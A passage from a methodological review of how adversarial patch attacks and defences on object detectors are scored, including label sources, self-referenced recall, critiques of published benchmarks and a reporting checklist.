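A simulator stores the position of every pedestrian, even one who is behind a parked lorry, hidden by fog or four pixels tall. Human annotators would usually leave such a person out. If the software labels everyone in the scene, this pedestrian counts as a miss both before and after the attack, even though no viewer would expect the detector to find them.

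Suppose a simulator labels 1,000 people, of whom 200 are hidden behind buildings. The detector finds 720 of the 800 visible people in the clean images and 240 in the attacked images.

| People who count | Clean recall | Recall under attack | Points lost | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 72% | 24% | 48 | 66.7% |
| The 800 visible people | 90% | 30% | 60 | 66.7% |

The hidden people make the detector look worse and make the attack look weaker when its effect is measured in points, but they don't change the percentage lost. They distort the raw success rate most, raising it from 70% of the visible people missed under attack to 76% of all the people.

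It is better to exclude objects based on their visibility and size in the scene than to exclude every object the detector misses on the clean images, which would bring back much of the problem with self-referenced scoring. *PADetBench* can output a mask of each object's visible pixels, and a second rendering without the surroundings would give the object's full outline. A researcher could then require, for example, that at least 30% of the object is visible and that it is at least 40 pixels tall. Applying these limits to the clean scene prevents an attack from changing which objects are scored. Detections of objects below either limit should count as neither right nor wrong.

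Fog and darkness need a separate rule because an object can be unobstructed and still invisible. One option is to report results for each weather condition. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant positions, attacks became more effective. The patterns probably show up more clearly on camera in good conditions, and more of the objects are detectable without an attack.

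#### Exact labels on unrealistic images

A simulator's labels are guaranteed to be correct, but a detector may react differently to a real scene. Schack and colleagues compared a real lighting change with a digital imitation. With a patch in the scene, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 under a coloured lamp but 0.14 when they recreated the colour change digitally with the best-matching settings, even though the labels were equally good in both cases. Simulated tests are therefore best for comparing attacks under identical conditions, with a filmed test to check whether the result holds outside the simulator.

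### Labels from another detector

The easiest way to label a large set of unannotated images is to use the predictions of a detector that isn't under attack, preferably one larger and more accurate than the victim detector. The victim then doesn't automatically score 100% on clean images, as it would if its own predictions were the labels, and it loses points for false alarms that the reference detector doesn't share. But the labels still omit anyone both detectors miss.

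Suppose there are 1,000 people in the images. The reference detector finds 850 of them and the victim finds 800, and neither has any false boxes. The victim's recall against the reference boxes depends on how much their misses overlap:

| Misses | People both detectors find | Victim's recall against the reference boxes | Victim's true recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 680 | 80% | 80% |
| Mostly shared | 780 | 91.8% | 80% |

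If the misses are unrelated, the reference detector's errors don't bias the victim's recall. In the second row, both detectors miss 130 people, who never enter the score. The 20 people only the victim finds count as false alarms.

Most misses are probably shared between detectors. People who appear small, dark or half-hidden are hard for every detector to find, and many detectors learn from the same COCO images and adopt the same labelling conventions. They may also share false alarms, such as mistaking a figure on a poster for a person.

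Combining several detectors helps less than expected because they can miss the same people. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of people, and a person is labeled if at least two detectors find them. If the misses are unrelated, the labels omit about 10% of people. If all three miss the same 15% of people and their remaining misses are unrelated, the labels omit about 16%. The detector under attack shouldn't be one of the three, because its own output would then help determine the labels it is tested against.

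#### Evidence from camera relocalisation

Research on camera relocalisation, a related problem, shows that the source of the labels can strongly affect a ranking. The task is to work out from a photograph where the camera was and which way it was pointing. People can't judge this accurately by eye, so most benchmarks take the "true" positions from a reference algorithm.

Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*, tested whether the choice of algorithm matters. They took two popular collections of indoor scenes with reference positions from depth cameras and calculated a second set of positions using structure from motion, which matches visual details between ordinary photographs.

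Neither set was clearly better. Each algorithm did best on the quantity it was designed to optimise. The positions from structure from motion fitted the matched image details more closely, while the original ones aligned the depth measurements better.

In some comparisons, switching between the two sets of labels nearly reversed the ranking of relocalisation methods. A modern trainable method beat a classical method almost ten years older under one set and lost to it under the other. Brachmann and colleagues explain that a method similar to the reference algorithm can reproduce that algorithm's small errors, which then count as correct answers. The differences between the two sets were so subtle that people checking by eye would probably miss them.

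The same bias could affect attack tests. If a Faster R-CNN model supplies the labels, another Faster R-CNN model may get a higher clean score than an equally accurate transformer, so its score can fall further under attack. But the size of the effect may be quite different for detectors, because the relocalisation example counts errors of more than one centimetre or one degree, whereas a slightly shifted box can still match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Missing and extra objects are a greater concern for detectors.

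In *ImLoc* (2026), a newer relocalisation paper, the method sometimes fails where different places look alike, and the reference positions can be wrong for the same reason. In one case, the labels put two photographs close together although they show different parts of a building. The paper recommends datasets whose labels also draw on other information, such as video sequences, motion sensors or laser scans. A filmed attack test could similarly use a second camera that records the person from an angle where the patch isn't visible.

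#### A small sample labelled by hand

Brachmann and colleagues note that human annotation works well for object detection but not for camera positions. Researchers who attack detectors therefore have less reason to rely on an algorithm for labels, even when they have thousands of unannotated images.

Researchers could label a random sample of 200 images by hand. If the sample contains 600 people and the detector finds 30% of them under attack, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because detections within the same image aren't independent. That is precise enough for most claims about patches. The sample would also show how many people the reference detector misses, which would help readers interpret its labels on the remaining images.

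Annotators can also correct the reference detector's boxes. They need to look for missing people as well as delete false boxes, since deletion alone won't add people whom both the reference detector and the tested detector missed.

### Consistency in place of labels

Software testers often face programs whose correct output nobody knows. One solution, called metamorphic testing, is to check whether the outputs for related inputs agree. A tester may not know the sine of a large number x, but sin(x) and sin(π − x) should be equal. If a program gives two different answers, at least one is wrong.

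Similar checks work for detectors and need no annotations, so they can cover any amount of footage. Mirroring a photograph should mirror the predicted boxes. If a detector finds a person in frames 10 and 12 of a film but not in frame 11, it probably missed them in frame 11.

Self-referenced scoring is a consistency test of this kind. It assumes that adding a patch shouldn't change the list of detected people, and counts the changes. It is legitimate as such a test, but like other consistency tests, it can't show which of two outputs was wrong, or whether either was right.

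Researchers who have only unannotated images can still measure how much a detector's output changes without an attack. They can mirror or slightly brighten the clean images, run the detector again, and score the new boxes against the ones it predicted originally, mirroring those too if needed. If this change alone lowers recall from 100% to 96%, then 95% recall with a patch is almost no evidence that the patch works.

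## Comparing detectors and defences

Self-referenced scoring works worst when a study compares detectors, because each detector is scored against a different list of people. A detector that finds few people in the clean images gets a short list, probably of people who are easy to detect.

Suppose detector A finds 95% of the people in a test set on the clean images and, under attack, still finds half of the people it found. Detector B finds 50% on the clean images and, under attack, still finds 60% of those. Neither detector produces false boxes or finds anyone under attack whom it missed on the clean images.

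| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall against annotations | 95% | 50% |
| Self-referenced recall under attack | 50% | 60% |
| Recall against annotations under attack | 47.5% | 30% |

Detector B scores 10 points higher than A under self-reference but 17.5 points lower against annotations. To match A against annotations, B would have to keep, under attack, 95% of the people it first found. The annotation scores assume that neither detector finds people under attack that it had missed before. Even if that assumption is wrong, B would draw level only if it found 35% of the people it had missed and A found none of those it had missed.

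Someone choosing a detector needs its absolute score under attack, and a paper that reports only the drop leaves this out, even if it scores detectors against annotations. If an attack lowers detector A's score from 95 to 47.5 and detector B's from 50 to 30, A loses more both in points (47.5 compared with 20) and as a percentage of its clean score (50% compared with 40%), but it still scores higher than B under attack.

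The two rankings can also be nearly identical. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, attacked 11 detectors with patches trained on each of them. Ranking the detectors by AP under attack gives almost the same order as ranking them by the share of clean AP they keep, which is roughly what a self-referenced test would measure. Only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 swap places, and they are close on both measures. All 11 have clean scores between 81% and 97%, so differences in clean accuracy have little effect on the order. The rankings are more likely to differ when detectors' clean accuracy varies as much as it does between A and B, or when a defence lowers clean accuracy.

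### A detector with constant output

The extreme case is a program that ignores the image and always returns the same "person" box in the middle of the frame. Its self-referenced score is 100% under every attack, so it scores at least as high as any real detector.

This proves that a detector can get a perfect self-referenced score while finding nobody. Such a score therefore can't establish accuracy under attack without separate evidence of clean accuracy. Real detectors with high self-referenced scores may still be accurate, and the scores may still be useful for comparing two attacks on one detector.

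The same program also looks robust on any measure based only on the drop in score. Its AP against annotations is close to zero both before and after the attack, so there is almost no drop, and only the absolute scores show that the program doesn't work.

### Whose labels for a defence

A defence may alter the image before it reaches the detector, for example by covering areas that look like an adversarial patch, or it may alter the detector, such as by training it on attacked images. Both kinds can also change the detector's output on clean images, so a researcher without annotations could take the ground-truth labels from either the undefended detector or each defended version.

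Suppose the images contain 1,000 people and no detector produces false boxes. The undefended detector finds 800 people on the clean images. A retrained detector finds those 800 plus 100 more, and under attack it still finds 70% of each group. A masking defence covers too much of each image, so it misses 300 of the original 800 even without an attack.

| | No defence | Retraining | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
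| People found, clean | 800 | 900 | 500 |
| People found under attack | 240 | 630 | 400 |
| Recall under attack, annotations | 24% | 63% | 40% |
| Recall under attack, undefended detector's labels | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Recall under attack, each version's own labels | 30% | 70% | 80% |

If each version supplies its own labels, masking ranks first because its labels omit the 300 people it causes the detector to miss on clean images, so they don't count as misses.

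If the undefended detector supplies the labels, ranking by recall gives the right order in this example, but the 70 extra people found by the retrained detector count as false positives. If those 70 rank above everyone else, the retrained detector's AP under attack is 62.2%. A defence that found only the same 560 of the original 800 people would score 70%, despite finding fewer people. The undefended detector's clean score is 100% by construction, so no defence can appear to improve on that score.

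Defences sometimes improve a detector's accuracy on unattacked images. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN on images with small adversarial patches and faint noise over the whole picture. On unattacked images of a computer-rendered person, the detector's AP rose from 86.4% to 92.5%.

### Four scores for each defence

When annotations are the labels, the researcher needs four scores, with and without the defence on both clean and attacked images. Comparing them shows how much the defence lowers the score on clean images and raises it on attacked ones.

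If the defence costs c points on clean images and gains g points under attack, and a share p of people wear the patch, it increases the total number of people found when

p > c/(c + g)

The masking defence loses 30 points on people without a patch and gains 16 on people wearing one, so it improves the overall result only if more than 65% of people wear a patch. This calculation works for recall but is only a rough guide for AP. It also gives every missed person equal weight, which an operator worried about a single intruder may not accept.

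*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that suit this calculation. Its defence is for detectors that find cars from above, at sites with only a few hundred labelled images. It trains the detector with random patches on the cars and blacks out the background for part of the training. The main measure is the detector's mean confidence over all the reference cars. The table compares the defence with ordinary training on images from the same site, when both are tested with printed patches on the car roofs. The motion-blur test used palm-sized model cars.

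| Test | Ordinary training, clean | ARMOR, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | ARMOR, attacked | Break-even share of patched cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Motion blur | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 45% |

ARMOR keeps 82% of its clean confidence on the side street and 91% under motion blur. The motion-blur result is better by this measure only because the clean confidence was much lower there.

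The measured effect of a defence also depends on which "undefended" detector it is compared with. Wang and colleagues test the detector before any training on images from the site, when its clean confidence is 0.83. ARMOR's clean confidence is 0.09 higher than that, but 0.04 lower than after ordinary training at the site. Ordinary training is the fairer baseline because it also uses images from the site, but without the defence.

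### Which labels recent studies use

None of four recent studies of defences says clearly where all its reference labels came from:

| Study | Information about the labels | Clean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Patches go on every labelled person; scoring boxes not named | With and without nine defences |
| Li and colleagues | Scoring boxes not named | With and without each defence for Faster R-CNN, neither for two other detectors |
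| Zhang and colleagues | Hand-drawn boxes for film; not stated for rendered images | Random clothing pattern instead of a clean test |
| Wang and colleagues | "Ground-truth objects"; who drew the boxes is not stated | With and without each defence |

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the undefended detectors average 92.70% on clean images, so they can't all be scored against their own output. The ground truth most likely comes from annotations, but the scores look high. At least 712 of the 1,000 source images come from COCO, and YOLOv2 gets 82.2% on the clean images, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 63.6% for YOLOv2 on people in COCO. An easier selection of images or labels from a strong detector could explain the difference.

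Li and colleagues write that they strictly followed the original configuration of each attack. For the patch of Thys and colleagues, that configuration used YOLOv2's clean predictions as ground truth. Faster R-CNN's clean AP of 96.2% on INRIA means its own boxes were not the ground truth, but either annotations or YOLOv2's boxes could have been. Ground truth is less of a worry for the rendered images, because the software that inserts the person can also supply the person's position.

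### How clean scores change the results

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers 11 defences and 13 attacks. The table shows six defences that locate suspected patches and then cover or fill them in. Scores are averages over the 11 detectors, and the clean scores come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | Clean AP | AP under attack | Share of clean AP kept |
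|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | 85.6% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| LGS | 86.6% | 71.6% | 82.6% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Jedi | 87.9% | 58.9% | 67.0% |

LGS beats NAPGuard and Jedi beats SAC when they are compared by the share kept. But NAPGuard has a higher AP than LGS, and SAC has a higher AP than Jedi, both on clean images and under attack. A test that took labels from each defended detector would probably also favour LGS and Jedi.

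Zheng and colleagues conclude that NutNet performs best, but it beats NAPGuard by only 0.6 points under attack and loses 3.3 points more on clean images. By the rough formula above, NutNet would be the better choice only if at least about 85% of people wore patches.

Li and colleagues test Faster R-CNN in a harsher way, by designing each attack with knowledge of the defence. Some of their results:

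| Defence | INRIA, clean | INRIA, patch of Thys and colleagues | Rendered person, clean | Rendered person, adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.9% |
| UDF | 69.1% | 19.3% | 84.9% | 2.2% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% |

UDF adds a trained frame around the image, and AdvOD is adversarial training with only faint noise. UDF keeps 28% of its clean AP on INRIA and LGS keeps 25%, so UDF looks slightly more robust even though it scores lower before and after the attack. PBCAT scores much higher than the others under both attacks and lowers clean AP on INRIA by only 0.8 points.

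Reference labels can't explain every disagreement between the two studies. Faster R-CNN with LGS averages 80.6% under attack in the benchmark but gets 24.1% in Li and colleagues' study, less than with no defence. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues optimised their patch against LGS, while the benchmark's main test used patches made using the undefended detector.

For the detector FCOS, Li and colleagues report only scores under attack. AdvOD lowers its AP under the patch from 53.9% to 29.9%, which could mean that the training made FCOS more vulnerable or simply worse on INRIA. Clean scores for both versions would have shown which.

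#### When a control replaces the clean test

Zhang and colleagues test printed shirts and trousers by comparing adversarial clothing with a random pattern on a rendered person. The random pattern is a useful control, but measuring how a defence affects the detection of people in ordinary clothes also requires a clean test.

| Version | Faster R-CNN, random pattern | FCOS, random pattern |
|---|---|---|
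| No defence | 88.5% | 63.7% |
| Adversarial training | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| SAC | 48.5% | 29.6% |

SAC roughly halves both detectors' scores. The other two studies found that it hardly affects clean images, so it probably misclassifies the random pattern as an attack and covers part of the person. An operator would want to know this because people do wear busy patterns, but it is a different problem from poor accuracy on ordinary clothes. Labels from the undefended detector could also distort the 28-point gain for adversarially trained FCOS.

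Despite these differences, none of the defences is effective against the adversarial clothing. AP stays below 7% with each of the nine defences on both detectors. On film, with hand-drawn labels, one set of clothes succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against every defence. For each of the four sets of clothes, the success rate with SAC or NAPGuard was exactly the same as with no defence, so these two apparently changed nothing that affected the outcome.

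Patch size can also affect how well a defence works. On INRIA, a defence called FNC raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 37.3% to at least 53% at the usual patch size. This advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues made the patch 1.5 times as long and optimised it against FNC.

### Confidence and AP can disagree

Mean confidence, the main measure in ARMOR, takes account only of the reference objects. A detector that reported a car everywhere with full confidence would therefore get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues also report AP, and their results for partial versions of the defence show why both are needed. The attack here is a digital patch designed with knowledge of each version:

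| Training | Clean AP | Mean confidence under attack | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied weather | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Plus random patches | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Plus blacked-out backgrounds | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Blacking out the backgrounds more than doubles the confidence but sharply lowers AP, because the detector falsely detects cars throughout ordinary backgrounds. The last stage of training, which mixes in complete images, removes most of these boxes.

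The first row has the opposite problem. Its AP of 0.95 overstates resistance to the attack because it includes very weak detections. The mean confidence is 0.14, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss most of the cars. The test set has only 63 images from one camera, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Certified defences

A certified defence can prove that no patch within stated limits, such as one square covering 1% of the image, will hide a particular object. The usual measure is certified recall, the share of objects for which the proof succeeds. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) both calculate it over all annotated objects, so an object the detector misses lowers the score.

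DetectorGuard pairs an ordinary detector with a second model that estimates where objects are, and raises an alarm if the second model finds something the detector doesn't report. An annotated object counts as certified only if the system detects it correctly on the clean image and, whatever the patch looks like, either detects part of it or raises the alarm. Without the clean-image condition, a system that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score.

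Xiang and Mittal also simulate a "perfect clean detector", which they assume a patch can fool. It returns exactly the annotations on clean images, so its clean AP on PASCAL VOC is 100%. With DetectorGuard, its certified recall is 28.6% for patches far from the object, 20.7% for patches close to it and 8.3% for patches on it. When YOLOv4 replaces it, the figures are 24.6%, 18.6% and 7.5%. Perfect clean detection therefore adds at most 4 percentage points, and DetectorGuard's second model is what limits certified recall.

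ObjectSeeker blacks out one side of the image at a time, along many different lines, and runs the detector on what remains. Some of these versions contain no trace of the patch. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if a box from such a version guarantees that the final output still overlaps the annotated object. In the main tests any overlap is enough, which is much more lenient than an IoU of 0.5. ObjectSeeker doesn't check the clean image separately, but the guarantee covers every possible patch content, including the original pixels. With the detector YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, ObjectSeeker certifies at least 58.9% of objects against distant patches, compared with 32.7% for DetectorGuard.

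Xiang and colleagues compare systems at the same clean recall, 80% on PASCAL VOC and 60% on COCO, by adjusting the confidence threshold. For detectors A and B, this would mean raising A's threshold until it found only 50% of people, as B does. The share kept and the recall under attack would then give the same ranking. But the comparison would leave out A's main advantage, that it can find 95% of people at its usual threshold.

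AP under a particular attack measures performance against that attack only. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, YOLOv3 attacked with one T-SEA patch has an AP of 69.2% when defended by ObjectSeeker and 87.4% when defended by NutNet. NutNet does better against that patch, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to other patches.

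## Checking a published evaluation and reporting one's own

Papers on patch attacks rarely describe their reference labels in one place. A reader can usually piece the information together by looking for six things in order:

1. Find the score on unattacked images. If it is exactly 100% for every detector, the labels almost certainly come from each detector's own clean output. Without a clean score, nobody can tell how much of a low score comes from the attack.
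2. Find out whose boxes determined where the patches went, and whose boxes counted as correct. A paper may say only that it follows earlier work, so the answer may be in the cited paper. If the source of the scoring boxes is unknown, the result can't support a claim about the share of people hidden.
3. If a detector supplied the labels, look for the reference threshold. Without it, a reader can't tell how many of the reference boxes were faint detections that almost any disturbance would remove.
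4. Look for a control patch. Without one, the effect of the pattern can't be separated from the effect of covering part of the person.
5. Look for images or objects that the researchers left out, and how many. Without that count, a success rate can't be converted into a share of all the people in the dataset.
6. If the text is silent on any of this, look in the released code.

The useful parts of the code are the lines that load the reference boxes and set the confidence and overlap limits. Running the scoring script on unpatched images is a quick test for self-referenced labels, which should give every detector 100%. Counting the reference boxes also helps. INRIA's original test labels contain 589 people, so a file with 700 boxes must come from somewhere else. Checking that the script reproduces at least one published number is also useful, because the code's defaults may differ from the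 settings used in the paper.

Most of this takes little space. T-SEA, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, covers everything except the reference threshold and the patch size in half a sentence, three table rows and a link to the code.

A missing item makes a result harder to interpret, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong. Calling something an error requires evidence, such as two contradictory statements in the paper.

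### Patch of Invisibility

Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, made natural-looking patches by querying a detector repeatedly, without access to its internals. A 2025 revision of the paper tests five detectors and includes a row without an attack:

| Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |

The paper says that the patches go on detected boxes, but not whose boxes count as correct in scoring. The row narrows down the possibilities:

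| Possible reference | Expected clean scores | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector's own clean boxes | 100 for all five | Mismatched settings lowered four of the scores, SSD-L's by 27.6 points |
| Annotations | Usually below 100 for all five | Tiny-YOLOv3 found every person and ranked no false box above a correct one |
| Tiny-YOLOv3's clean boxes for all detectors | 100 for Tiny-YOLOv3, less for the others | Nothing |

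The third option fits most easily, but the second is also plausible because the test images may have been easy. In the first version of the paper, Lapid and Sipper used INRIA images with only one person, and neither Tiny-YOLOv3 nor Tiny-YOLOv4 missed anyone on the clean images. Tiny-YOLOv4's later score of 93.0 doesn't necessarily conflict with that, since false boxes can lower AP even when the detector misses no one. A reader can't tell from the text which option is right and would have to check the code.

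The meaning of SSD-L's 72.4 depends on where the labels came from. If they are annotations, SSD-L is less accurate on these images. If they are Tiny-YOLOv3's boxes, SSD-L's boxes differ from them, perhaps partly because SSD-L finds people that Tiny-YOLOv3 misses.

Lapid and Sipper conclude that Tiny-YOLOv4 is the least robust of the five detectors and L-DETR the most robust. Those two have similar clean scores, so the difference in clean scores can't explain much of the gap between them. SSD-L is harder to rank because its clean score is more than 20 points below the next lowest, so its position may depend on whether one compares absolute scores or the share of the clean score lost.

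The paper has no plain control patch, which matters most for its weaker results. In the first version, patches at 25% of the box size caused the following average miss rates, depending on what the search tried to lower:

| Detector | Objectness only | Objectness and class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 21.9% | 67.0% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 40.4% | 40.6% |

In the tests by Hu, Kung and colleagues, a plain grey patch lowered the AP of the same two types of detector by 32 and 35 points. Those tests used a different measure and included crowded images, where covering probably does more harm, so the figures can't be subtracted from each other. Still, covering could account for much of the 21.9% but is unlikely to account for most of the 67.0%.

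The reporting is unclear, but none of this shows an error. The paper gives a clean score for each detector, so readers can at least calculate how much each attack lowered that score.

### TriPatch

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch called TriPatch. Its loss lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, shifts the boxes away from the person and interferes with non-maximum suppression. The reported mAP falls as low as 0.89% on INRIA and 0.40% on COCO for detectors used to train the patch.

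Yan and colleagues state that they use the detector's output on clean images as ground truth and that the clean mAP "is assumed to be 100%". They cite both Thys and colleagues and Hu, Kung and colleagues for this choice.

Measuring the clean score is more useful than assuming it, because a measurement would reveal any mismatch in settings. If the clean images actually scored 95% instead of the assumed 100%, the mismatch would account for 5 points of every reported drop. The paper also omits the reference threshold, a control patch and the number of excluded images. It doesn't specify whether the surrogate or the victim supplied the clean boxes in the transfer tests.

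The definition of mAP mentions "different IoU thresholds" without listing them. The thresholds matter particularly for this attack because one part of the loss shifts boxes, and strict thresholds count even small shifts as misses.

Despite these gaps, the near-zero scores are good evidence that the patch suppresses or displaces most of the detector's boxes. In the published controls on INRIA, plain patches left at least 59% of the AP, so occlusion alone is unlikely to explain a score of 1% unless the patches were much larger than those controls.

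#### Contradictions in the transfer results

The transfer results are less certain. The heading of the main table appears to put the victim detectors in the rows, while the text puts them in the columns. For a patch trained on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, the mAP is 1.15% if the heading is right and 44.25% if the text is right. The text is more plausible, because if the heading were right, the YOLOv2 patch would do more damage to six of the seven other detectors than to YOLOv2 itself.

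According to the text, the attacks also generally work better on INRIA than on COCO, but the table shows a lower mAP on COCO for 55 of the 64 combinations of detectors. Either the text or the table must be wrong in each of these contradictions, whereas the missing threshold is an omission. Neither contradiction affects the scores for patches tested on the detector they were trained on, because those scores are on the table's diagonal.

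#### Where the comparison scores come from

Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with five earlier attacks on INRIA and report the lowest mAP for TriPatch on all eight detectors. But 17 of the 40 scores for the earlier attacks match figures in the T-SEA paper or the paper by Hu, Kung and colleagues to two decimal places. Yan and colleagues probably copied those scores, since they used images of 640 × 640 pixels and the two older papers used 416 × 416.

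Copying published figures is common and can be reasonable, but here it affects the result. The table compares the scores that the TriPatch paper lists for two earlier attacks with those in the T-SEA paper, where each patch was trained on the detector it attacks:

| Detector | TriPatch | Patch of Thys and colleagues, as listed | Same attack, T-SEA paper | T-SEA, as listed | T-SEA, own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
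| YOLOv2 | 0.89% | 5.66% | 5.66% | 1.73% | 1.73% |
| YOLOv3 | 11.98% | 13.89% | 13.89% | 14.17% | 5.76% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.15% | 8.74% | 1.39% | 4.28% | 0.51% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.87% | 19.67% | 19.67% | 23.08% | 4.22% |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19% | 13.39% | 13.39% | 8.76% | 1.37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40% | 39.41% | 8.62% | 31.16% | 3.08% |

The scores listed for the patch of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN match those of Hu, Kung and colleagues, who tested a single patch trained on a YOLO detector. At least the Faster R-CNN score is therefore a transfer score, while the TriPatch score next to it is for a patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself. The like-for-like figure from the T-SEA paper is 8.62%, far below TriPatch's 28.40%.

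T-SEA's own published scores are also lower than TriPatch's on every detector in the table except YOLOv2. This doesn't show that T-SEA is the stronger attack, because the image sizes differ and the patch sizes may differ too. Larger images probably also let a detector find more small people, which changes the self-referenced labels even though the clean score stays at 100%. Finding out which attack is stronger would require running both in the same set-up.

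The copied scores also came without their controls. One of the five earlier attacks, UPC, has an mAP of 61.87% on Faster R-CNN. Hu, Kung and colleagues report the same figure, but they also report 61.54% for a grey patch used as a control, so UPC lowered mAP no more than the grey patch did on that detector.

#### The printed patch

Yan and colleagues also tested a printed patch, 24 cm on each side, at three distances up to 1.5 metres and three viewing angles, with 20 trials for each combination. The ground truth is simpler here because the researchers knew that a person was in view. They write that the detector found people when there was no patch, but they don't give that detection rate for each distance and angle. With 20 trials, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell that the patch often works, but not whether it works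 better at 1 metre than at 1.5.

### Reporting one's own evaluation

Where annotations exist, they should supply the main reference labels. Self-referenced scores can be a second measure, clearly labelled as such. An evaluation would then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the annotation version, the minimum object size and any regions to ignore before running a detector.
2. Put the adversarial patches on the annotated people, including those a detector misses. Make a second set of images with control patches in the same places.
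3. Run every detector on the clean, control and adversarial images, and save all boxes above a low confidence threshold.
4. Score the saved boxes against the annotations. Report all three scores for every detector.
5. Score the same boxes against each detector's own clean predictions, and give the reference threshold and the number of reference boxes.
6. Count the excluded images and objects, with a reason for each exclusion.
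7. Release the reference labels, image names, patch positions and saved boxes along with the scoring script.

The saved files of boxes matter because a detector's output can change when its weights or the image-resizing software are updated. If the original clean boxes are lost, a self-referenced score can't be reproduced exactly. The files are small, since each box needs only four coordinates, a class and a confidence.

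Scores copied from other papers belong in a separate part of the results table, with their source, image size and patch size. Readers can then directly compare the attacks that the researchers ran themselves.

#### A model disclosure statement

A paper can give the essential information in one paragraph. This example uses invented numbers:

> We scored all detectors against the dataset's human annotations (version 2), with IoU and confidence thresholds of 0.5. The 300 test images contain 1,120 annotated people. We ignored 120 people shorter than 40 pixels, together with any detections of them, and excluded no images. We put a patch on each of the other 1,000 people, whether or not a detector found them. The side of the patch was 20% of the height of the annotated box. Grey control patches had the same positions and sizes. As a second measure, we scored each detector against its own predictions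 on the clean images with confidence above 0.5. This measures change in the output, not accuracy. We have released the labels, patch positions and predicted boxes.

#### An example results table

The results for detector A come from the earlier example with 1,000 people, with an invented grey control added. Detector B is also invented.

| Detector | Images | People found | Recall, annotations | Precision, annotations | Self-referenced recall |
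|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 800 | 80.0% | 94.1% | 100% (850 boxes) |
| A | Grey patch | 710 | 71.0% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| A | Adversarial patch | 270 | 27.0% | 93.1% | 30.6% |
| B | Clean | 600 | 60.0% | 96.8% | 100% (620 boxes) |
| B | Grey patch | 545 | 54.5% | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| B | Adversarial patch | 250 | 25.0% | 96.2% | 40.3% |

Detector B keeps more of its original output under attack, but A still finds more people. Covering causes 9 of the 53 points of recall that A loses and 5.5 of the 35 that B loses. A full table would add AP at an IoU of 0.5, since most earlier papers report it.

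If the paper also gives an attack success rate, it should state the denominator.

### When self-reference alone is enough

Self-referenced scoring needs no second measure when the question is about the detector's output itself, such as the surveillance operator's question about suppressed alarms or a developer's question about whether a new version of an attack changes the output more than the last version did. Annotations would add little to either answer.

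It is also defensible when no labels exist and nobody can make them, for example because privacy rules prevent annotators from viewing the footage. If the researchers can view the images, they can label a small sample by hand instead.

In both cases the paper still needs a control patch, a reference threshold and the number of reference boxes. The wording of the claim should refer to boxes or output rather than people:

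| Self-referenced result | Supported claim | Claim that needs annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Recall falls from 100% to 30.6% | "The detector no longer reports 69% of its original boxes." | "The patch hides 69% of people." |
| On one detector, patch X leaves 10% recall and patch Y leaves 40% | "X removes more of this detector's original boxes than Y." | "X leaves fewer people detected than Y." |
| Under one patch, detector A keeps 31% and detector B keeps 40% | "B's output changes less than A's." | "B is more robust than A." |
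| A defence raises recall from 30% to 80%, using the defended detector's own clean boxes | "The defended detector's output is more stable." | "The defence helps the detector find more people." |

Researchers who can view the images can strengthen the first claim by checking a random sample of the clean boxes. This is faster than full annotation because they only judge whether each box contains a person and don't search for people the detector missed. If 12 of 200 sampled boxes are false, clean precision is about 94%, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. They could then use the formula given earlier to report that the patch hides at least about two thirds of the people this detector would otherwise find.
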